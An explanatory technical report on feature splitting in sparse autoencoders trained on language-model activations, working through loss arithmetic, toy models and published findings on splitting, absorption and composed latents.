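# When and where a sparse autoencoder latent splits: the tradeoff between sparsity, reconstruction and dictionary size

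## What does a sparse autoencoder pay for, and what counts as splitting?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part corresponds to a *latent*, a unit of the autoencoder that is active on some inputs and zero on the rest. When researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same activity, several latents that each cover part of a concept often replace one that covered all of it, which is called *feature splitting*. Researchers disagree about whether feature splitting shows how the language model organises its concepts or only how the autoencoder's training objective works.

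### Activations, features and latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the *activation vector*. In some layers each number belongs to one neuron. Studying the model by looking at what makes each neuron respond often fails, because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

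One explanation is *superposition*. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept its own direction in activation space and lets the directions overlap. A *feature* is such a direction, along which the activations vary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the term with a model in which an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. If the features are sparse, only a few of the weights are nonzero on any one input.

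An autoencoder has to find this sum without knowing the directions in advance. It has an encoder, which turns the activation vector $x$ into latent activations $f$, and a decoder, which turns those back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Row $i$ of $W_e$ determines when latent $i$ fires. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a latent is either off or positive. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the latent's *decoder direction* $d_i$, which is multiplied by the activation $f_i$ and added to the reconstruction. $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets. The reconstruction is therefore $\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$, which has the same form as the sum of features that the autoencoder is meant to recover.

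Many authors also call latents "features". Using separate terms helps when discussing splitting, because the dispute is about whether latents and features coincide, and the two equations don't guarantee that they do.

### What the loss charges for

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders to minimise the following quantity, averaged over the training data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

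The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the *L1 penalty*, which is the sum of all latent activations on the input, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. A higher $\lambda$ gives sparser latents and a worse reconstruction.

To see how the terms interact, suppose a single feature of unit length is present with strength 1, and a latent points in exactly its direction. If the latent fires with activation $a$, the loss on that input is $(1-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best activation is 0.95 and the loss is 0.0975, nearly all of it from the penalty. The loss would be 1 if the latent stayed off, so the latent fires, but slightly too weakly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, list this shrinking of activations among the drawbacks of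 the L1 penalty.

If decoder directions can have any length, a penalty on the activations alone can be brought arbitrarily close to zero without making them sparser. Doubling a direction's length and halving its latent's activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves that latent's penalty, and this step can be repeated. Bricken and colleagues therefore held every decoder direction at unit length. An alternative is to multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Dorrell (2026) showed in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that this version has the same solutions up to scaling.

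The same value of $\lambda$ can give a weak penalty in one paper and a strong one in another, because papers scale the terms of the loss differently. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the elements of the vector but sum the penalty over latents, and Dorrell writes the coefficient as $2\lambda$.

L1 is a stand-in for the quantity that researchers usually care about, which is *L0*, the number of latents active on an input. L0 ignores how strongly a latent fires. Two latents at 0.5 have the same L1 as one latent at 1, but twice the L0. Training relies on gradients, and a count does not supply a useful one, so the first language-model autoencoders used L1. Later designs control the count more directly:

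- JumpReLU autoencoders set to zero any activation below a threshold learned for each latent, and train with a penalty on L0 itself by approximating its gradient.
- TopK autoencoders keep the $k$ largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero. L0 is then fixed at $k$, and the loss needs no sparsity penalty.
- BatchTopK autoencoders, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, keep the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs. The average is $k$, but single inputs can use more or fewer. In one trained dictionary the count ran from a single latent on some inputs to more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so that an input's latents do not depend on its neighbours.

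The remaining quantity is *width*, the number of latents in the dictionary. Width is separate from L0, so a dictionary may hold millions of latents and use only a few dozen on each token. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. The researcher fixes the width before training. It does not appear in the loss, and an extra latent adds nothing to the loss until it fires. Training can therefore use spare latents in any way that lowers the error or the penalty, including ways that correspond to no feature of the model.

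### One base64 latent becomes three

The standard example of splitting comes from *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained a one-layer language model whose main processing block had 512 neurons. They then trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 8 billion activation vectors from that block. One series of runs varied only the width and kept the L1 coefficient $\lambda$ fixed, so the differences between its dictionaries cannot come from a change in $\lambda$.

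Some of the model's training text contains base64, which encodes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and two symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, which appeared to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, which together seemed to cover the same tokens, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

Bricken and colleagues found that one of the three latents fired mostly on letters within base64 and another mostly on digits. The third was harder to explain until they decoded the strings that activated it most and found readable ASCII text. They found no such text in the strongest examples for the other two latents.

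The digit latent offers some evidence that the division is real. Bricken and colleagues estimated how each latent changes the model's next-token predictions, and found that the digit latent supported another digit as the next token much less than the letter latent did. They attribute this to how the model's input is cut into tokens. Two digits in a row would usually have formed a single token, so another digit is unlikely after a single-digit token. The autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on the model's predictions, yet its finer latents matched a distinction that is useful for prediction.

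Other concepts also split as the dictionary grew. A latent in the smallest dictionary fired on "the" in mathematical prose and made continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. A counterpart in the 16,384-latent dictionary was specific to machine learning and made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. Some latents both split and merged from one dictionary size to the next, so the splits did not form a neat tree.

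### Two readings of the same observation

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary had no size limit. In their picture, these features lie in tight clusters of similar directions. A narrow dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own, so it covers a cluster with a few broad latents, while a wider dictionary captures more of the detail. The broad base64 latent would then be a summary of several finer features. Choosing the right width would also matter less than it might seem, because a small dictionary would describe the features accurately but in less detail.

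The rival reading is that the loss causes splitting. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that the L1 penalty may lead latents to represent common combinations of features instead of individual ones. One latent for a frequent combination can replace two active latents, which lowers the penalty. A narrow latent might then be a compound of broader features, which is nearly the reverse of the first reading. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that some latents in larger dictionaries descended from several latents of a smaller one, as we would expect if they were compounds. The merging that Bricken and colleagues saw also fits this reading, although they did not interpret it that way.

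Dorrell gives the most general version of the rival reading. He studied the mathematical problem that an autoencoder approximates, with the loss above but no restriction on how the encoder computes the latent activations. He proved that if a "labrador" feature is active only when a "dog" feature is, no optimal dictionary keeps both as separate latents with those firing patterns, unless their directions coincide. Instead, an optimal dictionary has latents that are never active together. If he is right, a broad latent can disappear from a wide dictionary without this being evidence that the language model lacks the broad concept.

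The two readings differ most on what happens as the dictionary keeps growing. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that splitting stops once every true feature has a latent. In Dorrell's analysis, it stops only when the dictionary has enough latents to give each distinct data direction its own, which for varied data means roughly one latent per data point. Gao and colleagues had already noted an extreme case in a footnote, where an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$ could reconstruct its inputs perfectly but reveal no structure.

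Neither side's argument settles the matter. The digit latent shows that some fine latents track real distinctions, but it cannot show that the loss favors only splits that do, or that the broad base64 direction is only a summary. Dorrell's conditions describe an ideal optimum, which a trained autoencoder may never reach because it has to compute each latent with one linear map and a simple threshold. Both readings can also be right, for different latents in the same dictionary.

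### Splitting and its neighbours

A finer dictionary can differ from a coarse one in several ways that look alike when one inspects individual latents.

- Splitting replaces a broad latent with several fine latents that each fire on part of its inputs, as when a latent for punctuation gives way to latents for question marks, periods and commas.
- A composed latent has a decoder direction that is the sum of two or more features that fire together, such as "red" and "triangle".
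- Absorption involves a parent feature and a child feature that fires only when the parent does: the parent's latent stays off where the child's latent fires, because the child's decoder direction has taken in the parent's direction.
- Hedging occurs when a dictionary is too narrow, and a latent mixes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.
- Over-splitting divides a concept into many latents that match no finer feature in the data.

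The punctuation and triangle examples come from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and *Feature Hedging* (2025) examines the fourth case in narrow dictionaries. The fifth term comes from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), which describes one binary attribute spread over ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small group of examples. The groups overlapped little, and none had a clear meaning.

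### Why the features have to be known

Distinguishing splitting from over-splitting, or a fine feature from a compound, requires comparing the latents with the true features, and nobody has a list of those for a language model. Indirect measures, such as how well a verbal description predicts when a latent fires, can mislead. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several such measures.

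In a *toy model*, the true features are known in advance. The experimenter chooses a direction for each feature, decides how often each one fires and which ones fire together, and adds up the active directions to make artificial activation vectors. The experimenter can then train an autoencoder on these vectors and compare each latent with the known features.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, built a toy model with four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. Each feature had strength 1 when active. The first fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features fired independently, a sparse autoencoder with four latents, one per feature, recovered every feature exactly.

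Chanin and colleagues then made the second feature fire only on inputs where the first was also active, while keeping its 5% firing rate, the feature directions and the width the same. One latent now fired for the first feature only when the second was absent. Another fired for the second feature, with a decoder direction equal to the sum of both features' directions. The autoencoder still correctly learned the features that had no such dependence. The first feature was present on every input where its latent had stopped firing, so the gap must have come from the training, not from a finer feature in the data. In a language model, the same pair of latents could be mistaken for a general concept and a separate, more specific one.

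When the true features are known, we can also measure how many of them the whole dictionary recovers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in their synthetic data, a figure nobody could compute for a real model.

Networks trained on artificial tasks can also be used to test whether splitting stops, because the design of the tasks limits how many meaningful features there can be. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained dictionaries on small networks of 64 hidden neurons that had learned three such tasks. As the dictionaries grew from 32 latents to 1,024, or from half the hidden width to 16 times it, the estimated number of features levelled off under a moderate L1 penalty but kept rising under a weak one. The levelling-off is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' conjecture,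 though it may not hold for dictionaries much larger than 1,024 latents. The continued rise under the weak penalty is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the rival reading, in which sparsity pressure alone makes latents split.

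## When is a fine latent cheaper than a broad one?

A latent can split even without a sparsity penalty, because two narrow latents often reconstruct a concept better than one broad latent does. That may be why the estimated number of features kept rising under a weak penalty in the networks trained on artificial tasks. In other cases, the penalty causes the split. A small example, worked out for this report using the loss defined above, separates the two causes.

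### A concept with two variants

Suppose a concept comes in two equally common variants, such as letters and digits within base64. The activation vector is $g + cu$ for one variant and $g - cu$ for the other, where the shared direction $g$ and the distinguishing direction $u$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and $c$ sets how far apart the variants are. Each activation vector then has length $\sqrt{1+c^2}$. Decoder directions also have unit length, and the decoder offset is zero.

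The earlier calculation for a feature of strength 1 extends to a vector $x$ of any length. If a latent's decoder direction points exactly along $x$, the loss $(\|x\| - a)^2 + \lambda a$ is lowest at $a = \|x\| - \lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda\|x\| - \lambda^2/4$.

The activation falls short by $\lambda/2$ regardless of the vector's length. The forum post *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives the same constant shortfall, up to a factor that depends on the dimension, and notes that the autoencoder completely loses any feature weaker than the shortfall.

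Now compare three dictionaries by their average loss each time the concept appears.

- **One broad latent** points along $g$ and fires on both variants. It misses the difference between them, which adds $c^2$ to the error. The loss is $c^2 + \lambda - \lambda^2/4$.
- **Two fine latents** point along $g + cu$ and $g - cu$, and only one fires at a time. The loss is $\lambda\sqrt{1+c^2} - \lambda^2/4$.
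- **A broad latent plus two detail latents** points along $g$, $u$ and $-u$. The difference needs two latents because an activation cannot be negative. The broad latent and one detail latent fire each time, and the loss is $\lambda(1+c) - \lambda^2/2$.

The formula with detail latents holds if $c$ is larger than $\lambda/2$, since the latents for details weaker than this shortfall stay off. $g$ is the best direction for a lone latent as long as $c$ is clearly below 1. With $c = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the losses are as follows.

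| Dictionary | Latents held | Latents firing | Squared error | L1 penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad latent | 1 | 1 | 0.2525 | 0.0950 | 0.3475 |
| Two fine latents | 2 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.1068 | 0.1093 |
| Broad latent plus two details | 3 | 2 | 0.0050 | 0.1400 | 0.1450 |

### Which part of the loss drives the split

The fine pair has the lowest loss, but for a different reason in each comparison. Replacing the lone broad latent with the fine pair lowers the loss through better reconstruction: squared error falls by 0.25, while the L1 penalty rises by about 0.012. The penalty rises because a fine latent has to produce a vector of length 1.118, compared with 1 for the broad latent.

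If the dictionary has room for both fine latents and the data contain no noise, the fine latents give a lower loss than the broad latent at every L1 penalty $\lambda$ under which the broad latent fires. They reduce the loss by $c^2 - \lambda(\sqrt{1+c^2} - 1)$, which is positive whenever $\lambda$ is below $1 + \sqrt{1+c^2}$. That limit is always above 2, and the broad latent already stops firing at $\lambda = 2$.

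A fine latent has almost the same squared error as the broad latent with its details, so nearly all of the reduction in loss comes from the L1 penalty, which falls from 0.1400 to 0.1068. The broad latent and its detail reach $g + cu$ along two sides of a right-angled triangle, and the penalty counts both sides, whereas a fine latent follows the shorter hypotenuse. The total reduction in loss is $\lambda(1 + c - \sqrt{1+c^2}) - \lambda^2/4$. It disappears at $\lambda = 0$, where both dictionaries reconstruct the concept perfectly with zero loss.

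Sparsity causes splitting when the dictionary has room for both the broad latent and latents for its details. But if a narrow dictionary has only the broad latent, adding latents would divide the concept even without a sparsity penalty, so sparsity isn't the cause. In either case, we can't infer from the split whether the language model uses $g$ as a concept of its own. The fine latents show that the data vary along $u$, but they would lower the loss even if the model used $g$ and $u$ separately.

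The size of $c$ also affects the two savings differently. With $c = 0.1$ and the same $\lambda$, the loss is 0.1075 for the broad latent, 0.0980 for the fine pair and 0.1050 for the broad latent with details. Making the variants five times more alike cuts the fine pair's saving over the lone broad latent by a factor of 25, from 0.238 to 0.0095, because that saving depends on $c^2$. Its saving over the broad latent with details falls only by a factor of about 5. When the variants differ only slightly, splitting a latent therefore does little to improve reconstruction, but it still reduces the penalty compared with using a broad latent with details.

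Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, prove a more general form of the comparison involving details. They take a concept with activation $z_1$ and an additional, perpendicular component with activation $z_2$. Two separate latents have an L1 penalty of $z_1 + z_2$, whereas one merged latent has a penalty of $\sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2}$, which is smaller when both are active. Their formula for partly merged directions gives the opposite trend to the one their text describes, but this does not affect the comparison between fully separate and fully merged latents. The proof assumes equal reconstruction, so it does not cover the lone broad latent, where the comparison depends mostly on reconstruction.

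### A downhill path between the two arrangements

A lower loss would matter less if training had to pass through a higher loss to reach it. Shi and colleagues describe a path that avoids this, for a parent and a child feature that both have strength 1. The parent's direction is gradually added to the child latent's decoder direction, while the parent latent's activation falls by the same amount wherever the child is present. The reconstruction stays exact throughout, and the penalty on inputs with both features falls steadily from 2 to 1. At the end, the parent latent no longer activates on those inputs, which is the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in their toy model.

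Shi and colleagues let the child's decoder direction grow longer along the way, which makes the drop in the penalty look larger than it would be in an autoencoder with unit-length directions. If we account for that length, the penalty falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41), and it still falls at every step.

The concept with two variants has a similar path. Each detail latent takes in a growing share of $g$, and a negative offset in the encoder reduces the broad latent's activation by the same share. Apart from the small shortfall in activation, the reconstruction does not change, and the total activation falls from $1 + c$ to $\sqrt{1+c^2}$. By the end, the broad latent no longer activates on either variant, so training can use it for something else.

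Shi and colleagues show that an autoencoder with separate, correct latents can lower its loss by moving away from them. As they note, their calculation covers a single family of solutions with perpendicular features and no offsets, so it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs the parent.

### Details that vary in strength

A fine latent's decoder direction is fixed, so the ratio between the shared part and the detail is too. The arithmetic so far used the same $c$ for every input. If the strength of the detail varies between inputs, one merged latent cannot match all of them, and the assumption of equal reconstruction in Jin and colleagues' proof fails.

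Suppose the detail has mean strength $c$ and standard deviation $\tau$ within each variant. A detail latent can follow the variation, because its activation is free to rise and fall. A fine latent leaves an extra squared error of $\tau^2/(1+c^2)$. The fine pair is then cheaper than the broad latent with details only if

$$\frac{\tau^2}{1+c^2} < \lambda\left(1 + c - \sqrt{1+c^2}\right) - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}.$$

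For $c = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.21. With a weaker penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$, the limit drops to about 0.07. A detail whose strength varies widely therefore favors the broad latent, especially when the penalty is weak. A wider dictionary could reverse this by adding separate fine latents for weak and strong forms of the detail.

### Charging for the number of active latents

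An L0 penalty replaces the sum of activations with a fixed charge $\mu$ for each active latent. An active latent then has no reason to fire too weakly, and the three costs become simpler:

- One broad latent costs $c^2 + \mu$.
- Two fine latents cost $\mu$, since only one fires.
- A broad latent plus two details costs $2\mu$, provided that $c^2$ is larger than $\mu$. Otherwise a detail latent costs more than the error it removes, so it stays off.

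With $c = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the losses are 0.35, 0.10 and 0.20. They rank in the same order as under L1, but L0 does not penalize splitting a lone broad latent, because a longer vector incurs no larger penalty than a short one. The fine pair lowers the loss by $c^2$ compared with the lone broad latent, and by the smaller of $c^2$ and $\mu$ compared with a dictionary that also has details.

TopK autoencoders have no explicit sparsity penalty, but the limit on active latents creates a similar pressure. If a concept needs both a broad latent and a detail latent, it uses two of the $k$ active latents on that input, while a single fine latent uses one. Jin and colleagues make this argument, adding that the autoencoder can use the freed latent to reconstruct another feature.

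We can also plot a concept's loss under the L0 penalty against its number of latents, to show how much each further latent reduces the loss. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) uses such curves to study how autoencoders divide their latents among features. In its simplest case, a feature of strength 1 has a loss of 1 with no latent and $\lambda$ with one, and further latents don't reduce it. At $c = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the concept with two variants has a loss of 1.25 with no latent, 0.35 with one and 0.10 with two. The first latent reduces the loss by 0.90 and the second by only 0.25, so when latents are limited, the second may reduce the total loss more if it is used for another concept, depending on how often each concept appears.

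Trained dictionaries show signs of both causes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 to 12,288 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small. They replaced groups of latents in a smaller dictionary with the latents from the next larger one that had similar decoder directions. On average, these swaps lowered both the number of active latents and the reconstruction error.

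Splitting a broad latent that is active on its own should lower the error without changing the number of active latents. Replacing a broad latent and its detail latents with a finer one should reduce the number of active latents and leave the error unchanged. An average drop in both suggests a mixture of the two cases, although some swapped latents resembled several latents of the smaller dictionary, so not every swap was a simple split. The forum post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* puts more emphasis on sparsity, reporting that the finer latents represent similar information and mostly reduce the sparsity penalty.

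### Can the encoder keep two fine latents apart?

The fine pair has a low sparsity penalty only if each latent stays inactive on the other's variant. The encoder must achieve this with one linear map and a threshold, even though the two decoder directions are similar. At $c = 0.5$ their cosine similarity is 0.6. If each encoder row were a copy of the decoder direction, a fine latent would receive an input of 1.12 on its own variant and 0.67 on its sibling's. With a plain ReLU and no offset, both latents would therefore fire on either variant.

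The encoder can solve this by tilting each row away from the sibling. Let $A = \sqrt{1+c^2} - \lambda/2$, the activation that the fine latent should have on its own variant. The encoder row for $g + cu$ can then be

$$w = \frac{A}{2}\left(g + \frac{u}{c}\right).$$

This row gives $A/2 + A/2 = A$ on $g + cu$ and $A/2 - A/2 = 0$ on $g - cu$, so the latent does not fire on the second variant. The sibling's row has $-u$ in place of $u$. The smaller the difference between the variants, the larger the angle must be between a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction. Their cosine similarity is 0.8 at $c = 0.5$ and only 0.2 at $c = 0.1$.

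Bricken and colleagues saw this kind of tilt in their trained autoencoders. The three base64 latents had similar decoder directions, but their encoder rows pointed further apart, which helped to distinguish the kinds of base64 string. A replication published with their paper found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between the encoder row and decoder direction of the same latent. Splitting may not explain all of that gap, since encoder rows also tilt to avoid interference from unrelated features. In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till allowed for such a tilt by assuming separate encoder and decoder weights, because a latent for one feature occurring alone needs an inhibitory weight to stay off when another feature is also present.

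Tilting can amplify noise in the data. Any row that gives $A$ on one variant and zero or less on the other must have a component of at least $A/(2c)$ along $u$, whatever offset the encoder uses. This component multiplies the noise along $u$, so the noise enters the activation at about its original size when $c = 0.5$ but about five times larger when $c = 0.1$.

This can cancel the gain from splitting. Suppose the noise along $u$ is small and symmetric, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and ignore the L1 penalty. With the rows above, the fine pair has an average squared error of $\sigma^2(1+c^2)/(8c^2)$, while the broad latent has $c^2 + \sigma^2$. At $c = 0.1$, the broad latent has the lower error once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.03, even though the variants are still easy to tell apart. At $c = 0.5$, the same noise adds less than 0.001 to the fine pair's error. The 0.03 threshold is not a hard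 limit, because a trained encoder could tilt its rows less, although the sibling would then sometimes fire.

A JumpReLU latent can instead use its threshold to set the sibling's input of 0.67 to zero without reducing its own activation. The threshold must lie between the inputs from the two variants, which differ by $2c^2/\sqrt{1+c^2}$, or about 0.45 at $c = 0.5$ and 0.02 at $c = 0.1$. When the variants are very similar, even a small change in the strength of the whole concept can push an input over the threshold.

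Michaud and colleagues found that variation in strength can stop latents from splitting in trained autoencoders. They trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points around a circle, where a concept has a continuous range of variants instead of two. As they added latents, each covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slowly until dozens of latents covered the circle. When the points also varied in strength, with lengths between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders did not divide the data this way and the loss soon levelled off.

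The encoder's threshold probably explains this. For a latent to fire only within 15 degrees of its direction on points of length 1, the threshold must be about 0.97. A point of length 0.5 never reaches that threshold, while a point of length 2 passes it anywhere within 61 degrees, so the latent also fires on many points that belong to its neighbors. The concept with two variants avoids this problem because its tilted rows need no threshold above zero and don't fire on the other variant at any strength.

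### Contexts and topics

A passage often combines a context, such as mathematics or physics, with a topic that can appear in several contexts. With $m$ contexts and $n$ topics, a dictionary can have one latent for each context and one for each topic. This takes $m + n$ latents, and two are active on every input. Alternatively, it can have one latent for each combination, which takes $mn$ latents, but only one is active on each input.

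Leask, Bussmann and colleagues illustrate this with three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents represents a blue square by activating "blue" and "square", while a dictionary with nine has a single latent for blue squares. If each color and shape is a perpendicular feature of strength 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss per input is 0.195 with separate latents and 0.139 with the combined latent. With an L0 penalty of $\mu$ per active latent, the combined latent lowers the loss by $\mu$.

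The encoder can build such a combined latent with an ordinary threshold. The latent's encoder row is the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions, so its input is twice as large on a blue square as on a blue circle or a red square. A threshold at the lower value keeps the latent off unless the shape is both blue and square.

Giving each combination of context and topic its own latent saves the same amount per input however many combinations there are, but the number of latents needed grows with the number of combinations. With two contexts and two topics, separate and combined latents both take four. With three of each, combined latents take nine instead of six. Ten of each take 100 instead of 20, and a hundred of each take 10,000 instead of 200. A wide dictionary therefore has room for combinations that a narrow one does not, and small families of combinations give the same saving per input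 as large ones with far fewer extra latents. This count assumes that every input has exactly one context and one topic. If features also occur alone, the result depends on how often they fire together.

A commenter in an online discussion of feature splitting used this tradeoff to predict that, given enough width, an autoencoder would replace latents for topology, mathematics and physics with latents for "topology-in-math" and "topology-in-physics", because the narrower latents fire more sparsely. With a strong sparsity penalty and too little width, the autoencoder might have no topology latent at all, since the improvement in reconstruction might not justify activating a second latent alongside the one for mathematics or physics.

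The arithmetic supports both halves, but mathematics and physics also occur without topology, so the dictionary still needs a latent for each of them. That makes four latents instead of three, with one firing on topological text instead of two. The topology latent can be missing because activating a second latent for a detail of strength $c$ does not reduce the loss if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$ under L1, or if $c^2$ is below $\mu$ under L0. With $\mu = 0.1$, an autoencoder would leave out details weaker than about 0.32. The comment reported no experiment, so "topology-in-math" remains a prediction.

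Bricken and colleagues found that some latents in their narrow dictionaries responded to a context and others to a single token, such as "the". In larger dictionaries, latents for a token in a particular context often replaced these, and one dictionary had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. The researchers suggested that one might view such latents as a two-dimensional family, with context as one dimension and token as the other.

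The pattern matches a move from $m + n$ latents to $mn$, but the language model could also have a separate feature for each combination. The predictions these latents support fit both explanations. For example, the latent for "the" in machine-learning text made nouns from that field more likely. A dedicated feature would do this, but so could the sum of two broader features, one that made nouns more likely and one that made machine-learning vocabulary more likely.

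## How often must two features fire together before they share a latent?

If the dictionary has a spare latent, any amount of joint firing is enough in principle. A latent for the pair lowers the sparsity penalty whenever both features fire and adds nothing to the loss otherwise. How often they fire together matters when latents are scarce, because the pair's latent then replaces a latent that would represent another feature, or one of the pair when it fires alone.

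### The price of a composed latent

In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till considers three features and a dictionary with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often fire together in roughly fixed proportions, while feature 3 is rare. Ideally, each feature would have its own latent. Till argues that the L1 penalty may instead favor one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone, and one for both together. Feature 3 then has no latent, so studying the dictionary would not reveal it.

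To put numbers on this, let the three features have strength 1 and orthogonal directions $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ of unit length. When features 1 and 2 fire together, a composed latent along $f_1+f_2$ cuts the L1 cost from about $2\lambda$ to $\sqrt{2}\lambda$ and L0 from 2 to 1, as in the earlier example of the blue square. With the small shortfall in activation included, each joint firing lowers the loss by

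$$(2-\sqrt{2})\lambda - \frac{\lambda^2}{4},$$

which is 0.056 at $\lambda = 0.1$.

Leaving out feature 3 raises the loss by $(1-\lambda/2)^2$, or about 0.90, each time it fires. The third latent is therefore better used for the composition of features 1 and 2 only if they fire together more than 16 times as often as feature 3 fires. This threshold falls from about 170 at $\lambda = 0.01$ to 2.4 at $\lambda = 0.5$. With an L0 penalty of $\mu = 0.1$ per active latent instead, it is 9.

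The saving also requires the two single latents to stay off when the composed latent fires. A commenter on Till's post asked how an encoder could do that, since feature 1 alone points partly along $f_1+f_2$. The encoder can use the rows $f_1-f_2$, $f_2-f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$, with an offset of $-1$ on the third. The three latents then receive 1, $-1$ and 0 if only feature 1 is present, and 0, 0 and 1 if both features are present. Apart from a rescaling of the third row, this is the firing pattern Till described.

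Till accepted that adding a fourth latent would capture feature 3 if features 1 and 2 always fire in the same proportions. If the proportions vary, the fourth latent may instead represent features 1 and 2 in a different ratio, and feature 3 may still be missing.

A composed latent can appear even when its features are unrelated. In one online toy experiment, researchers trained an autoencoder with eight latents on four orthogonal features. Each feature fired independently on 20% of inputs, so any two fired together on 4%. The autoencoder learned one latent for each feature and one for a particular pair. When both features in that pair were present, only the pair's latent fired. Of the remaining three latents, one duplicated a feature and two never fired. A second composed latent, for the other two features, would have lowered the penalty further, but training did not find it. In a dictionary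 with spare latents, a composed latent is therefore weak evidence that its features are associated in the data.

Till used frequency to explain the order in which splits appear. A narrow dictionary would have a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, and a wider one would add a latent for "the" in text about topology, which is less common.

### Four features in a plane

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested Till's argument on four features, which we can think of as two colors and two shapes. Every input had one color and one shape, and the four combinations were equally common. Feature strengths ranged from 0 to 1. They first trained a small network to compress the four features into two dimensions. The network stored the colors in opposite directions along one axis and the shapes in opposite directions along the other.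 They then trained autoencoders with four latents on the resulting points.

With only two colors and two shapes, composed latents had no cost in width. Anders and colleagues tried three versions of the data:

- When the color and the shape always had equal strength, all five autoencoders trained at one setting learned mostly pairs. Only one of them recovered even a single original feature.
- When the two strengths varied independently, the autoencoders learned pairs more cleanly, at nearly every learning rate and L1 coefficient.
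- When 75% of inputs had only a color or only a shape, each pair occurred on just 6.25% of inputs. More autoencoders found the original features, but no setting produced them reliably.

They also tried Till's proposed remedy, an extra penalty on similar decoder directions. It did not help, because the four pair directions are as far apart as the four original ones.

Readers of the post questioned whether the autoencoders had made a mistake. One commenter noted that a plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes and that the autoencoder receives only the points, not the axes the experimenters intended. Four directions rotated by 45 degrees describe the points completely, so the commenter considered them a success. Another noted that with equal strengths every point lies on one of two diagonals, which makes the pairs the natural description. Anders agreed that the true features of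 that dataset were not the ones the post had claimed.

The first objection is overstated, because the L1 penalty differs between the two sets of axes. For equal strengths $A$, the activations sum to $2A$ with the original directions and $\sqrt{2}A$ with the diagonal ones. For independent strengths, the points fill a square, and two latents fire on almost every input with either set. If reconstruction is exact, the activations then sum to 1 on average with the original directions and 0.94 with the diagonal ones, so the diagonals reduce the L1 penalty by only 6% and don't change L0. The second version of the data is therefore a poor example of Till's mechanism, in which one active latent replaces two.

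An input with a single feature lies on an original axis, so its sum of activations is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large with diagonal latents. For independent strengths, the original directions have the lower average sum once such inputs make up more than about 22% of the data. At 75%, the average sums are 0.63 for the original directions and 0.77 for the diagonals. The autoencoders that still learned pairs had therefore missed a solution with a lower penalty, so the penalty does not explain those cases. Till commented under the post that even with equal strengths, few of the trained autoencoders came close to the best solution for their own loss. He suggested that they might get stuck because the model has so few dimensions.

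The width comparison is also unusual, because with more colors and shapes, the pairs would soon outnumber the features and each pair would be rarer. Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to recover the original features in that case but did not test this.

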